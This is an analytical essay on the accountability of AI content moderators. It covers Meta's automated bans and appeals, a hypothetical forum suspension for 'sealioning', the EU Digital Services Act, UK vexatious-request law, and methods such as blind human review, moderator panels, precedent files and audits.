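A 2020 experiment by Vaccaro and colleagues, which Atreja and colleagues summarise, found no difference in how fair people considered various appeal designs. Participants used a space for explanations to defend themselves, supply context and question the policy, and many asked for a human review. The cases were hypothetical, and participants always lost, whatever they wrote. The experiment therefore suggests that a better form may not console people who are certain to lose, but it doesn't show how people feel about a process that could change the decision.

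### When AI also handles the appeal

In March 2026 Meta announced that AI would do more of the work of judging accounts and handling appeals. *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) confirms that the company has begun using more advanced enforcement systems. Several people have since described losing an account and finding nobody to talk to.

Camille Hanson and her husband run an English-teaching business from Portugal and had nearly a million followers. Meta flagged their accounts for deletion over alleged fraud. Hanson appealed, and a week later she received a message that the decision was final. Constantin (2026) recounts her case from a New York Times investigation in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* and describes the rejection as automated. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals.

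In September, Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook account and her Instagram accounts. *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported that her only recourse had been AI chatbots. Ault's appeal over the Facebook account closed within minutes, according to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), and Meta never told her which rule she had broken. When The Canadian Press asked about the case, Meta referred it to a blog post about its support tools. EU law requires platforms to involve staff in deciding complaints, but it does not cover Ault because she lives in Canada.

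A Meta spokesman told the Times that the company's new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. If that is right, those five bans are not evidence against the new tools. None of the cases concerned bad faith, and because they come from people who sought out journalists or campaigners, they cannot show how common wrongful bans are.

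However, Meta's figures do not show how well it corrects the mistakes that remain. Suppose human staff make 1,000 mistakes and appeals correct 400, leaving 600 people with a wrongful decision. If AI makes 13% fewer mistakes, or 870, but automated appeals correct only 200 of them, 670 people are left with a wrongful decision, 70 more than with human staff.

An appeal to the same model is a particularly weak check because the model may repeat its mistakes. Suppose 800 of a model's 1,000 removals are correct. A second reviewer who is right 80% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent of the model's, would uphold 640 of the correct removals and 40 of the 200 wrong ones. Of the 680 upheld removals, 94% would be correct, so the second opinion would be informative.

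Now suppose the platform asks the same model again. In the study of the word "you", a current model repeated its earlier answer on 97.6% of comments. If it did so equally often whether it had been right or wrong, it would uphold about 781 correct removals and 195 wrong ones. Of the removals it upheld, 80% would still be correct, so the platform would learn nothing from the review. In practice, a model may change its answer more often when it was wrong, which would make a second run slightly informative, but a model that misreads persistence as bad faith will usually do so again.

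The same problem affects borderline cases. If a model always calls threads like Colin's bad faith, it will uphold its own decision on nearly every appeal. If a platform replaced human reviewers with this model, its reversal rate on such threads could fall from 40% to almost zero, even though four in ten competent moderators would still disagree with the decisions.

An AI can be more useful when the appeal contains something new. If Colin points to a message in which he accepted an answer, a model can check that the message exists and reconsider the thread with it included. A different model may also catch some errors, though models often make the same ones. A human reviewer who sees the first decision and its reasons is not fully independent either.

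### What appeals can reveal

Appeals are better at improving individual decisions and rules than at measuring accuracy. The simplest benefit is that they can supply missing context. Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. Even careful examination of the posts would not have revealed the hack, but she could explain it. She sent identity documents and contacted Meta employees, yet Constantin reports that nothing worked until the Times intervened. On r/pics, a moderator valued the appeal form because it supplied context that people's posting histories usually lacked.

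Appeals can also set precedents for moderators to follow in similar cases. The Oversight Board compared the bullseye pictures with its earlier decisions on political speech, where it had found some apparent threats to be rhetorical. It found no sign that the pictures were rhetorical and upheld the ban. The Board also makes recommendations, which can affect far more people than its individual rulings. Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026) records that Meta had responded to 326 of them by December 2025. According to the Board's *Annual Report 2024* (2026), Meta had implemented or made progress on 74% of the recommendations the Board had made since 2021, although "progress" may fall well short of a changed rule.

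An appeal body can uphold a decision and still find the standard behind it unclear. In the bullseye case, the Oversight Board found that Meta gave the threshold for a 30-day posting restriction as five strikes on one page and ten on another. Meta also told reviewers to consider "user behavior and recent activity" when deciding whether to disable a dangerous account. The Board considered this instruction so broad that two reviewers with the same information could reach unjustifiably different outcomes. But it also warned that overly detailed instructions can make reviewers miss obvious harm, and it asked for a fuller framework that still leaves room for judgment.

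The case drew more than 750 public comments, mostly from people who did not understand why they had lost their accounts or thought the reason was wrong. The commenters were not a representative sample, so their complaints cannot establish an error rate, but Meta can use them to learn which explanations people fail to understand.

A forum can learn more from its appeals if it records why each decision changed. The moderator who restores Colin's message could note that he supplied a new fact, that the first moderator misapplied the rule, or that she judged the same facts differently. If most reversals in sealioning cases are of the third kind, the forum needs to decide what its standard means before it blames the first moderators.

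## Can a contested decision by an AI moderator be accountable?

Suppose the forum's AI moderator, without human involvement, suspends Colin for 30 days and tells him only, "We have suspended your account for sealioning." Six in ten of the forum's moderators would have sanctioned him and the rest would not, so nobody can prove the decision right or wrong. The forum can still be accountable for it. Accountability means that an identifiable party has to explain a decision, face a challenge to it, and correct it or bear the consequences, all of which is possible even when competent people disagree.

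### The parts of accountability

Colin needs to know who is responsible. "We" could mean the volunteer moderators, the forum's owner or the company that supplies the model, and each could blame another. Whoever can overrule the model or switch it off should be responsible, because anyone else can only pass Colin's complaint along.

The forum also has to publish its standard before applying it. Colin can't easily tell from a ban on "bad faith" whether asking a sixth question would break the rule. The forum can't anticipate every case, but it can publish the factors its moderators consider, with some examples. If the model's instructions are longer than the public rule, they are part of the standard too.

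The word "sealioning" is an accusation against Colin with no reason given. A reason would refer to the thread, as the earlier notice about his hidden message did, so that he could argue that the reason is false or doesn't justify 30 days.

Someone open to persuasion must then consider his reply soon enough to matter. If appeals take three weeks, he will have served most of the suspension by the time he wins. Whoever accepts his answer must also be able to lift the suspension and delete it from his record, so it doesn't count against him next time. If a badly worded instruction caused the mistake, that person should be able to get the instruction changed for everyone.

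These requirements are separate from whether the decision was right. A forum that bans an obvious spammer without any explanation has decided correctly but met none of them. A suspension could meet all of them even if the moderators disagree about whether it was right.

### The case against delegation

A forum can count the mistakes a model makes about spam, but for sealioning it often has no agreed answer to compare the model's decisions with. Huang (2024) points out in *Content Moderation by LLM* that researchers usually treat human moderators' decisions as the correct answers, although people disagree about hard cases. Even the US Supreme Court had dissents in 26 of the 43 free speech cases it decided over about 20 years. High accuracy can therefore conceal poor judgment. If 950 of 1,000 cases are easy and 50 are contested, a model that matches every easy decision and tosses a coin on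 the rest will still score about 97.5%.

That problem affects human moderators as well. Neumann and colleagues argue that a model differs because it cannot take responsibility for its output, so it should only assist the people who make the decisions. Their claim about models is hard to dispute, but it doesn't follow that nobody is responsible. A forum that installs a keyword filter can answer for the filter's removals, even though the filter can't.

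The argument is more convincing as a point about incentives. Priya, the moderator who approved hiding Colin's message, has a reason to hesitate because she may lose other members' respect if she keeps suspending people unfairly. An owner who has never opened the thread has much less reason to worry about one automatic suspension among thousands.

A model can give reasons for its decision, but they may not be the ones that produced it. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it gives the considerations that led to the decision, and fluency is not evidence that an explanation is faithful. Chance and Chang's tests showed that a model's explanations can change more than its decisions. A model that flags harmless comments for containing "you", as in Yue and Vance's study, is unlikely to cite the pronoun as its reason. Kath and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which language models often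 left the harmful expressions out of their explanations of toxic posts until the researchers wrote more careful prompts. None of this work measured faithfulness directly or involved sealioning, but it is enough to make an untested explanation poor evidence of how a model reached its decision.

A forum can test explanations by changing the facts they mention. If the model's stated reason for suspending Colin is that he repeated a question, the forum could edit the thread so that his last question is new and run the model again. If the model still suspends him, repetition wasn't necessary to the decision. Another stated reason might have been enough by itself, so the forum should also remove all the stated reasons at once. It could then restore the thread and change something the explanation left out, such as which side of the argument Colin is on. If that reverses the decision, the explanation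 omitted a cause.

The forum could also adopt the model's reasons as its own and withdraw any suspension they don't support, regardless of how the model reached its decision. It would then not need to rely on those reasons being faithful in individual cases. This would protect Colin from an unsupported accusation, but it wouldn't reveal selective enforcement. A model could suspend opponents of cycle lanes and overlook supporters who behave the same way. Every suspension would have an accurate and sufficient reason, so only a comparison across many cases would expose the bias.

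*Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) found similar problems in the software US government agencies used to make decisions about welfare benefits and air travel. Programmers often changed the rules when they translated them into code. Colorado's benefits system asked food stamp applicants whether they were beggars. It also illegally applied income limits to breast cancer patients on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. Nobody had debated these changes, and the system kept no record of how it had reached each decision.

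Citron concluded that agencies should not automate decisions best left to a standard, because software fixes the outcome for each set of facts in advance. That premise fits language models less well, since they can apply "no bad faith" to a thread that no programmer imagined. But Keydar, Mor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bending the Rules* that AI systems work through "rules by the millions", vast networks of tiny rules that escape ordinary oversight. If so, Citron's concern still applies, because the model behaves as though someone had decided how many questions amount to bad faith, even though nobody in the community chose that number or can find it written down.

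Citron's main remedy, an audit trail, suits a forum well. For Colin's suspension, it would contain the messages the model received, the prompt, the model version, the decision and explanation, and the name of anyone who approved the decision. Without that record, a moderator hearing his appeal could not tell whether the model had also received Ines's accusation, or whether it would make the same decision if given last month's prompt again.

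### The case for delegation

Human moderators often fail the same tests. They disagree about contested cases, and many give no reasons. In the Reddit logs that Alipour and colleagues studied, moderators and filters had left an interpretable reason for only about 16% of the comments. A forum can require a model to give a reason every time. That gives Colin something to dispute, even if the reason isn't faithful.

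The working conditions of paid moderators strengthen this case. Dave Willner, who helped write Facebook's early content rules, told a Harvard audience that outsourced moderators are ineffective because they are typically badly paid, poorly trained and traumatised by what they see, according to Just Security's *Is Generative AI the Answer for the Failures of Content Moderation?*. A company that replaced exhausted contractors with a model would not necessarily lose careful human judgment, because the contractors may never have had time to exercise it. Willner also suggested that language models could explain policies and decisions to users, as Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* reported.

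A forum can also examine a model far more thoroughly than it can examine a person. *Safeguarding Decentralized Social Media* (2024) tested six openly available models on more than 50,000 posts from hundreds of servers on Mastodon, a network of communities that set their own rules. Experts who reviewed the results thought the models' assessments were close to their own, although some wanted the models to recognize "highly sarcastic" posts better. Those models are now old, but no new volunteer could judge 50,000 practice posts before starting work. A model can also reconsider Colin's thread with one sentence changed and no memory of the original, which Priya could not do.

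These advantages depend on someone running the tests and acting on the results. An untested model with a secret prompt is less accountable than Priya, who can at least answer questions about what she did. The arguments on each side therefore support the view that a forum can delegate part of the judgment if a named party accepts responsibility for it, keeps the record and can reverse the result.

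### Legitimacy instead of accuracy

Huang argues that people should judge AI moderation mainly by its legitimacy, meaning whether a platform can justify its use of power and whether users have reason to accept it. In easy cases, legitimacy requires accuracy, speed and transparency. People may never agree on the result of a hard case, so legitimacy there requires good reasons and a chance for users to take part.

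In Huang's account, a case can be hard because the facts are complex, the rule is vague, several rules conflict, or the wording of a rule defeats its purpose. Colin's thread has at least three of these features. Nobody knows how he has treated other people, "bad faith" is vague, and the ban on wearing people down conflicts with the presumption of good faith. Each calls for a different justification. The moderator can address the missing facts by saying that it could not establish his motive, but to address the conflict between rules it needs to explain why the forum put Ines's peace ahead of Colin's question.

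Accuracy still matters in a hard case. Whether Colin repeated a question and whether Ines had already said she was finished are both matters of fact, and a thoughtful explanation can't make up for a forum getting them wrong.

Huang thinks language models can contribute most by separating hard cases from easy ones, drafting explanations, gathering context and helping users to participate. Gathering context is probably the safest of these jobs, because a person can check whether a quoted message exists. Separating hard cases from easy ones is riskier, because models' confidence has been an unreliable guide to which comments divide people. Drafting explanations is also riskier, because a model that can write a persuasive explanation for suspending Colin can write an equally persuasive one for leaving him alone.

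A legitimate process may also fail to satisfy the people it affects. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed 93 US Facebook users four decisions each, about posts chosen because people disagreed over them. The researchers randomly varied whether a post stayed up and who participants believed had made the decision: a paid contractor, an algorithm, an expert panel or a jury of users. Participants rated the decision-maker on five questions about trust, fairness and authority, for a total score between 5 and 25.

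Expert panels scored 1.8 points higher than algorithms and 1.7 higher than juries. Their lead over contractors was smaller and could have been due to chance. But each one-step increase in participants' agreement with the outcome added about 1.9 points, about the same as the gap between algorithms and expert panels. 51% of participants ranked algorithms the most impartial of the four, yet 34% ranked them the least trustworthy.

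The participants were bystanders who read short descriptions of each process, and the "algorithm" gave them no conversation or detailed reasons. The study therefore can't show how Colin would react to a current AI moderator that quoted his messages. It suggests that a forum should not use his satisfaction to measure accountability, because he will probably dislike any process that suspends him. The forum would do better to measure whether he received a reason he could check and whether his answer could have changed the result.

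### How law makes bad faith arguable

Lawmakers also have to deal with people who misuse a procedure, and they often list what a decision-maker must consider. Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to warn people who frequently post manifestly illegal content, then suspend them for a reasonable period. Platforms must also temporarily stop processing reports and complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones.

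Colin's polite questions are legal, so the article would not require anyone to suspend him, but a forum could use the same method. As reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the article requires platforms to consider the number of abusive items, their share of everything the person submitted, how serious the misuse was, and the person's intention "where it is possible to identify it". The last phrase lets a platform decide without claiming to know what the person intended. Platforms must also publish their policy on misuse, with examples of the facts they take into account.

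British freedom of information law offers a closer parallel to sealioning. Anyone can ask a public authority for information, but the authority may refuse a "vexatious" request. In 2010 Alan Dransfield, concerned about public safety, asked Devon County Council for the design drawings of a pedestrian bridge at a rugby ground and the results for its lightning protection system. According to Local Government Lawyer, he had made earlier requests, and the council refused this one as vexatious. Panopticon's *Vexed by Vexatiousness?* (2015) explains that the courts had to decide how far someone's past conduct could count against a request that was inoffensive in itself. A moderator faces much the same question when one person sends a twentieth polite message.

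The first tribunal ordered the council to release the information. The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision because the first tribunal had misapplied the legal test, and it found the request vexatious. In a passage quoted in Panopticon's *Vexatious and manifestly unreasonable requests*, Judge Wikeley suggested considering four themes: the burden on the authority, the requester's motive, the value or serious purpose of the request, and any harassment or distress to staff. The themes are not exhaustive, but tribunals still apply them, as a 2026 decision published by Open Court Data shows.

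Dransfield lost again in the Court of Appeal in 2015, but the court put more emphasis on the value of the request. It first asked whether there was any reasonable foundation for thinking the information would be useful to the requester or the public. According to an Upper Tribunal summary, motive can count as evidence if the decision-maker can be sure enough of it. Even someone acting out of vengeance may have a reasonable foundation for a request if it seeks important information. The court also set a high bar for finding a request vexatious, partly because a bad motive does not normally stop a person from exercising a legal right, as the case note *Dransfield v The Information Commissioner* explains.

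The four themes can organise the argument about Colin:

| Theme | What the thread shows | What remains a matter of judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Burden | Colin asked six questions. Ines answered four, and he could have settled at least two by opening the report | How much questioning a person with no duty to reply should have to tolerate |
| Motive | He conceded nothing and remarked on his own civility, but made no boast or threat | Whether this says anything reliable about his aim |
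| Value | His question about Harbour Road tested what Ines had claimed, and she had not answered it | How much its value to other readers counts once Ines has left |
| Harassment | He was polite, but posted another question after she said she was finished | Whether one further message is enough to count |

The UK's information regulator, the ICO, advises authorities in *How do we consider burden, motive and harassment?* to look at the number, pattern, duration and breadth of requests. Earlier requests count for less if the authority answered them badly or not at all, which would help Colin with the question Ines ignored. Refusing help out of hand counts against a requester, and asking for information they already have may too. Colin had a link to the report, but a moderator would have to decide whether he left it unopened as a tactic or out of laziness.

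The guidance also describes "vexatiousness by drift". One man spent 15 months disputing the authenticity of a painting that the state had accepted in place of inheritance tax. He eventually asked for all the information that his own emails had generated, and a tribunal found little public interest in that request. But the ICO warns that people can have good reasons for changing their questions, as journalists do when one answer leads to another. Colin's questions moved towards Ines's original claim about Harbour Road. Only his remark about civility shifted the subject to how she was treating him.

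On these facts, the British test would probably not justify suspending Colin. His best question had obvious value, and nobody could be very confident that his motive was bad. The result might change if he had asked five other people the same questions and ignored their answers, because repeating the questions would then have less value and his motive would be clearer. However, the test assigns no weights, so two moderators could fill in the table identically and still disagree. They would at least know which line they disagreed about, and Colin would know which one to challenge.

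A council has a legal duty to answer requests, whereas Ines can leave whenever she likes, so the forum needs less justification for telling Colin to stop addressing her than a council needs for refusing a request. But a 30-day suspension needs more justification than a council's refusal, because it stops Colin from asking anybody anything on the forum, while a council that refuses a vexatious request refuses only that request.

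### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Act covers services offered to people in the EU, wherever the provider is based. The text adopted in 2022, published by the Council of the European Union, contains duties that correspond to most of the parts of accountability:

| Article | Duty | What it would mean for Colin | Exempts micro and small firms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Offer a means of contact that does not rely solely on automated tools | He could get past a chatbot | No |
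| 14 | Publish clear, unambiguous terms, including how the service uses algorithms and human review | He could find out what the forum forbids and that a model applies the rules | No |
| 15 | Report yearly on moderation, including the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools | He could see how often the forum's system goes wrong | Yes |
| 17 | Give a clear and specific statement of reasons | He would learn the facts relied on, the term he broke, any use of automation and how to appeal | No |
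| 20 | Provide a free complaints system for at least six months, supervised by qualified staff | His complaint could not be decided solely by automated means | Yes |
| 21 | Engage with an independent dispute body | He could seek an outside decision, though it would not bind the forum | Yes |

The exemptions do not apply to a service that the EU has designated as a very large platform.

Colin's one-line notice would fall well short of Article 17 because it contains no facts, does not disclose that a model made the decision and does not mention an appeal. Article 14 would be harder to satisfy, since a standard such as "no bad faith" is almost inherently ambiguous. A forum could reduce the ambiguity by publishing factors and examples, as Article 23 already requires for the kinds of misuse it covers.

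The Act does not generally forbid a platform to let a model make the first decision. For complaints, qualified staff must supervise the decisions, which cannot rest solely on automated means, but the article doesn't specify how long a person must spend on each case or what they must read. A platform could try to comply by having someone approve a model's answers in bulk, which would give Colin little chance of persuading anyone.

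Ines has weaker protection. Article 16 requires services to respond to people who report content they consider illegal, and to disclose any automation used to handle the report. Sealioning is rarely illegal, so that article gives her no clear right to an answer. Article 21 also involves a judgment of sincerity, because a user who loses before a dispute body doesn't have to reimburse the platform's costs unless the user "manifestly acted in bad faith". The word "manifestly" sets a high threshold, which is sensible when the penalty might deter honest people from complaining.

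The Act also leaves EU data-protection law in force. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions made solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly significant effects. A month-long ban from a hobby forum may not be significant enough, but losing an account that supports a business could be.

### Editorial freedom and volunteer forums

In the United States, Colin would usually have no comparable rights against a private forum. The First Amendment restrains the government, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court's majority treated a platform's choices about which posts to display as protected expression. Justice Barrett, who agreed with the result, questioned whether this protection would cover removals that owners had handed over to an AI tool. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act also shields services from civil liability when they remove,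 in good faith, material they consider objectionable.

This freedom lets a support group and a debating forum set different limits without persuading a court that those limits are right. But it also makes accountability depend on what the owner chooses to offer. Colin can leave and criticise the forum elsewhere, but that won't get him a reason for the decision or a second hearing.

On volunteer forums, accountability is often personal. Members may know a moderator, argue with her in public and see her apply the same rule to her friends. That can work better than a company's complaints form, though it works badly if the moderator's friends also hear the appeals. An AI moderator can weaken this relationship even if the community still writes the rules. Neumann and colleagues warn that moderators may keep a model's instructions secret because they fear people will find ways around them. Members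 would then be arguing about the public rule without seeing the instructions the model applied.

The EU's Digital Services Act applies unevenly to some online communities. A small company that hosts a forum is exempt from the Act's complaints system but must still give reasons for its moderation decisions. On a large platform such as Reddit, the duties fall on the company that provides the service, and it is less clear how far the company must answer for a volunteer moderator's ban.

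### Judging motive, conduct or burden

A forum could make its decisions easier to defend by writing more rules that apply whatever a member's motive, like the one against addressing someone who has ended a conversation. Another such rule might tell members not to repeat a question after a full answer unless they say what is missing. An AI moderator can quote the messages that broke such a rule, and the forum doesn't have to search anyone's history for clues to their character.

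Judging burden also involves considering who receives the requests. The ICO describes a dispute over land in which one man, according to a small parish council, had sent it 215 emails between 2014 and October 2017. A part-time clerk and a few councillors spent about five hours a month dealing with them. The tribunal accepted that his requests had a serious purpose and found that he had not deliberately harassed anyone, but it still considered the burden significant and said it could cause a feeling of harassment. The Cabinet Office had less success when it argued that it had too few suitable staff to review files on relations with Libya, because accepting that argument would have let large authorities avoid their duties by assigning too few staff to them.

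A forum could make a similar distinction. Colin's six questions might be a nuisance to Ines but a normal morning's work for the council's press office. Not every burden justifies a sanction, though. In *Dransfield revisited*, barrister Robin Hopkins summarises the usual reasoning of public authorities that a request may have some value and still impose a disproportionate burden. A moderator who applied this to Colin would have to weigh Ines's time against the usefulness of an answer about Harbour Road, so a judgment of value would replace the judgment of motive.

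Rules about conduct and burden also catch sincere people, such as someone with a poor grasp of statistics who needs the same answer three times. These rules are therefore better suited to mild sanctions, like hiding a message or asking someone to leave a thread, than to long bans.

A conduct-only rule misses other cases. It is little help with a single loaded question, because nothing has been repeated. It treats a man who is confused by the report the same as one who boasts elsewhere about wearing Ines down, although the second is far more likely to start again. It can also miss coordination. If ten people agree to ask Ines one polite question each, none of them has repeated anything or ignored a request to stop.

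Motive therefore still matters for severe sanctions and organised campaigns. If a moderator finds the message in which the ten people planned their questions, the forum has a good reason to suspend them. The forum should include that message in the suspension notice, name the person who made the decision and let each of the ten say whether they took part.

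## What oversight do AI moderators need?

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would gradually give advanced AI systems more of the moderation work on Facebook and Instagram and rely less on the outside companies that supply human moderators. It promised to switch only once the AI consistently outperformed its existing methods. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by late June. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a Financial Times report, says Meta planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year.

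In November, Meta employees described the results to the Guardian. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the newspaper's account of "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that employees also told the newspaper that the AI had trouble with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and that people found it harder to get mistakes fixed. Meta replied, as it had to the New York Times, that in tests its newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations.

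A few insiders can't show how common the problems are. Meta has the data to do so, but gave only the two percentages in its reply.

### Checking Meta's claim

Meta publishes one measure of its mistakes, explained in *Precision* (2025). It samples posts that it acted against, has people label whether each one violated its policies, and calculates the share that did. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), this share was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. Roughly one in 11 of its actions against Facebook posts was therefore a mistake by Meta's own standards.

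If the 13% refers to the same kind of mistake, it could still mean either that the system makes 13% fewer wrongful removals or that the share of its removals that are wrong is 13% lower. Suppose human reviewers remove 910 posts correctly and 90 wrongly, and a system that finds 10% more violations removes 1,001 correctly. Under the first meaning, it removes 78 posts wrongly. Under the second, it removes about 85 wrongly, which is only 6% fewer than the humans did.

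An outsider would need several other facts to check the claim. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) provides some of the available information by describing how the company tests its systems.

| What an outsider would need | What Meta has disclosed |
|---|---|
| What counts as a mistake | A definition for its precision figures, but none with the 13% |
| Which humans the AI outperformed | It compares new systems with its most experienced reviewers before using them, but its November reply mentions only "humans" |
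| Results for each policy | Separate early results for scams, impersonation and sexual solicitation, but none for harassment |
| Results for each language | The systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, but the 13% is a single average |
| How it counted contested cases | For precision, two people may label a post, and a third decides if they disagree |
| Which model it tested | Nothing with the 13% |

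How contested cases are handled matters most for judgments of bad faith. Once the third person has voted, a two-to-one decision counts the same as a unanimous one. Meta could publish how often it needs the third person, which would give outsiders a rough measure of how often its labellers disagree.

An average can also hide worse performance on contested cases. Suppose humans make 500 mistakes in a test, 20 of them on contested cases, and an AI makes 435, 40 of them on contested cases. The AI has made 13% fewer mistakes overall but twice as many on contested cases.

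It is also unclear whether the figures describe Google's Gemini or Meta's own model, Muse Spark. Meta was already citing the same 13% and 10% in June, when the Financial Times reported that the company had told staff to switch from Gemini to Muse Spark. The Financial Times also reported that the models learn from human reviewers' past decisions. If the people labelling the test share those reviewers' habits, the test will count the habits as correct.

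### Does human review work?

Meta has promised that people will still make the most complex decisions, including the final decision when someone appeals the disabling of an account. This is hard to reconcile with the case of Camille Hanson, whose appeal over her business's accounts reportedly ended in an automated rejection. Either no person made the final decision, or she could not tell that one had.

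Even a genuine human review may offer little protection. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examines laws that let governments use algorithms as long as a person oversees the decision. Green argues that if people can't oversee algorithms as lawmakers intend, these laws reduce scrutiny of the algorithms without fixing their problems. Oversight should therefore be checked to see that it works before anyone relies on it. The argument also applies to companies, which can end a complaint by saying that a person approved the decision, even if nobody examined the thread.

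People sometimes accept a computer's wrong recommendation when they would have reached the right answer by themselves. Psychologists call this automation bias and have studied it mainly in fields such as aviation and medicine. No published experiment seems to have measured how strongly it affects moderators who judge sincerity. They may be especially prone to it, because a wrong label on a thread like Colin's isn't obviously wrong. A reviewer who sees "sealioning" above six polite questions can easily find support for the label.

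The forum could avoid this by asking the reviewer for a decision before revealing the AI's. Suppose both have to judge something with a correct answer, such as whether Ines had already answered a question. If each is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 58% of cases and be right in 84% of those. The forum can send the other 42% to someone else.

Now suppose the reviewer sees the AI's answer first and copies it in half of the cases. The two will agree on 79% of cases, but they will be right in only 75% of those. The forum will find fewer cases that need another look, and its statistics will seem to show that people have more confidence in the AI.

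Asking the reviewer first takes longer, because the reviewer has to read the thread without a summary. Having the AI quote relevant messages without giving a verdict might save time, but quoting only Colin's repeated question and his remark about civility would still suggest a verdict. The reviewer should read the thread and record a decision before seeing the AI's reasons. If the AI has found a message the reviewer missed, the reviewer can change the decision, and the forum should record both decisions.

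The forum can use old cases to measure how much reviewers defer to the AI. It could show some reviewers a wrong recommendation and others none, then compare how many in each group make the same mistake. Reviewers' decisions in these tests should not affect real accounts. If reviewers nearly always follow the wrong recommendations, requiring their approval does not protect users from the AI's mistakes.

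### Panels for contested cases

*Venire* tested a system that sends some cases to several moderators. A model trained on a forum's records predicts how each moderator would vote, and the system can give priority to cases where the first moderator's decision conflicts with the predicted majority. If the model predicts that only 20% of the team would sanction Colin, a decision to sanction him gets a priority of 0.8 and a decision to leave him alone gets 0.2.

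The researchers simulated this on comments that five people had each rated for toxicity. A second rater judged the high-priority comments, and a third broke any tie. Sending a third of the comments to these panels made decisions almost as consistent with the five-person majority as sending all of them. When paid crowdworkers instead applied a real rule from r/ChangeMyView, getting a similar result required sending 60% of cases to a panel.

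Panels help most when one moderator has made a decision that most colleagues would reject. They help little when moderators are evenly divided on a case, as the earlier example of a three-person panel showed.

The researchers also interviewed eight Reddit moderators about the idea. Six thought the model could expose disagreements that moderators were missing, but five raised concerns about workload and three about delay. One said that a decision made after three days hardly matters, because by then "the post is gone". Another suggested using the panel to review decisions after moderators had acted on them. That would suit a temporary limit on Colin's replies but work poorly for a ban, since he couldn't post while he waited for the review.

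Independent votes matter on a panel too. The prototype hides colleagues' votes until a moderator has voted, but it offers a forecast of how the team will vote. A forum should also hide the forecast until the moderator has voted.

### Precedent files

Panels take a lot of work if they have to repeat the same argument for every new case. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) tested a method that reuses earlier decisions. Software finds past cases with similar wording, and a person or language model marks which are close enough to count as precedents. The outcomes of those precedents then determine the new decision.

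They tested the method with members of three Reddit communities, who decided whether to keep or remove comments, and with two demographic groups, who rated toxicity. In four of the five groups, precedents led to higher accuracy than written guidelines, by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points for people and 20.8 to 32.9 for language models. Accuracy here means agreement with the answers already recorded for each group.

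The improvements were statistically significant only when precedents were binding, meaning that their outcomes determined the decision even if the decision-maker would have chosen differently. This suggests that people are better at recognising a similar case than at deciding what should follow from it. But binding precedents preserve old mistakes, so moderators need a way to overturn a precedent and reopen the cases that relied on it.

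Searching for similar wording is also a poor way to find precedents about sealioning. In the Bluesky study, giving models the most similar past posts made them flag too many new ones. A better file would record the facts that moderators considered important, such as whether the person asking had received an answer, whether the target had ended the conversation and whether the person had done the same to others. A moderator could then search for conduct like Colin's, even in disputes about a different subject, such as gardening.

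Publishing the file would let members see how the forum applies "bad faith", but it would also preserve embarrassing disputes about real people. Removing names isn't enough to hide their identities, because anyone can search for a quoted sentence. The forum could publish short paraphrases and let moderators see the original threads only when they need them.

### Audits and re-testing

Panels and precedents can improve the decisions that people examine, but many of an AI moderator's decisions go unquestioned, and only a random audit will reliably find the mistakes among them. Meta's precision measure samples removals this way, including those that nobody appealed. It can't detect Ines's problem because it leaves out posts that stayed up. A forum should also sample reports that the AI dismissed and conversations that nobody reported.

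A general sample of removals will include very few for bad faith, such as sealioning. If an audit of 1,000 removals finds that 9% were wrong, the margin of error is about 1.8 percentage points, precise enough for most purposes. But if only five of those removals were for bad faith, the forum learns almost nothing about how accurate those decisions are. It should therefore sample bad-faith removals separately. If it audited 400 of them and found that 30% were wrong, the margin of error would be about 4.5 points.

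Two people should judge each audited case without seeing each other's decisions. How often they disagree shows how consistently people apply the standard, and the forum can compare that rate with how often they disagree with the AI. *Venire* cites an audit of a large discussion forum in which moderators disagreed with each other on about 23% of 222 comments. If an AI on that forum disagreed with each moderator about 23% of the time, an auditor couldn't conclude that it agreed with them less often than they agreed with one another.

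Audit results can change just because the auditors changed their methods. In late 2025, Meta reported an increase in bullying and harassment on Facebook. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes the increase largely to better reviewer training and new procedures, which affected how people labelled the samples. A forum can distinguish real changes in behaviour from changes in auditing methods by having people relabel some old cases under the new procedures.

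An AI auditor can also miss errors that it shares with the AI moderator. Meta has begun using AI to help measure how much violating content people see. If the measuring system and the moderating system both mistake sarcasm for abuse, the mistake won't appear in the figures. Having people label a random part of the sample would expose it.

Testing before launch isn't enough either, because a system can fail later. Meta reported that a bug briefly more than doubled its false positives near the end of 2025. Daily monitoring can catch a sudden change like this. To catch subtler ones, the forum should rerun its fixed set of old cases every month and after every change to the model, the prompt or the policy, and examine every decision that changed. Comparing only accuracy scores can miss these changes, because two models that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on as many as 20% of cases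 if they make mistakes on different cases.

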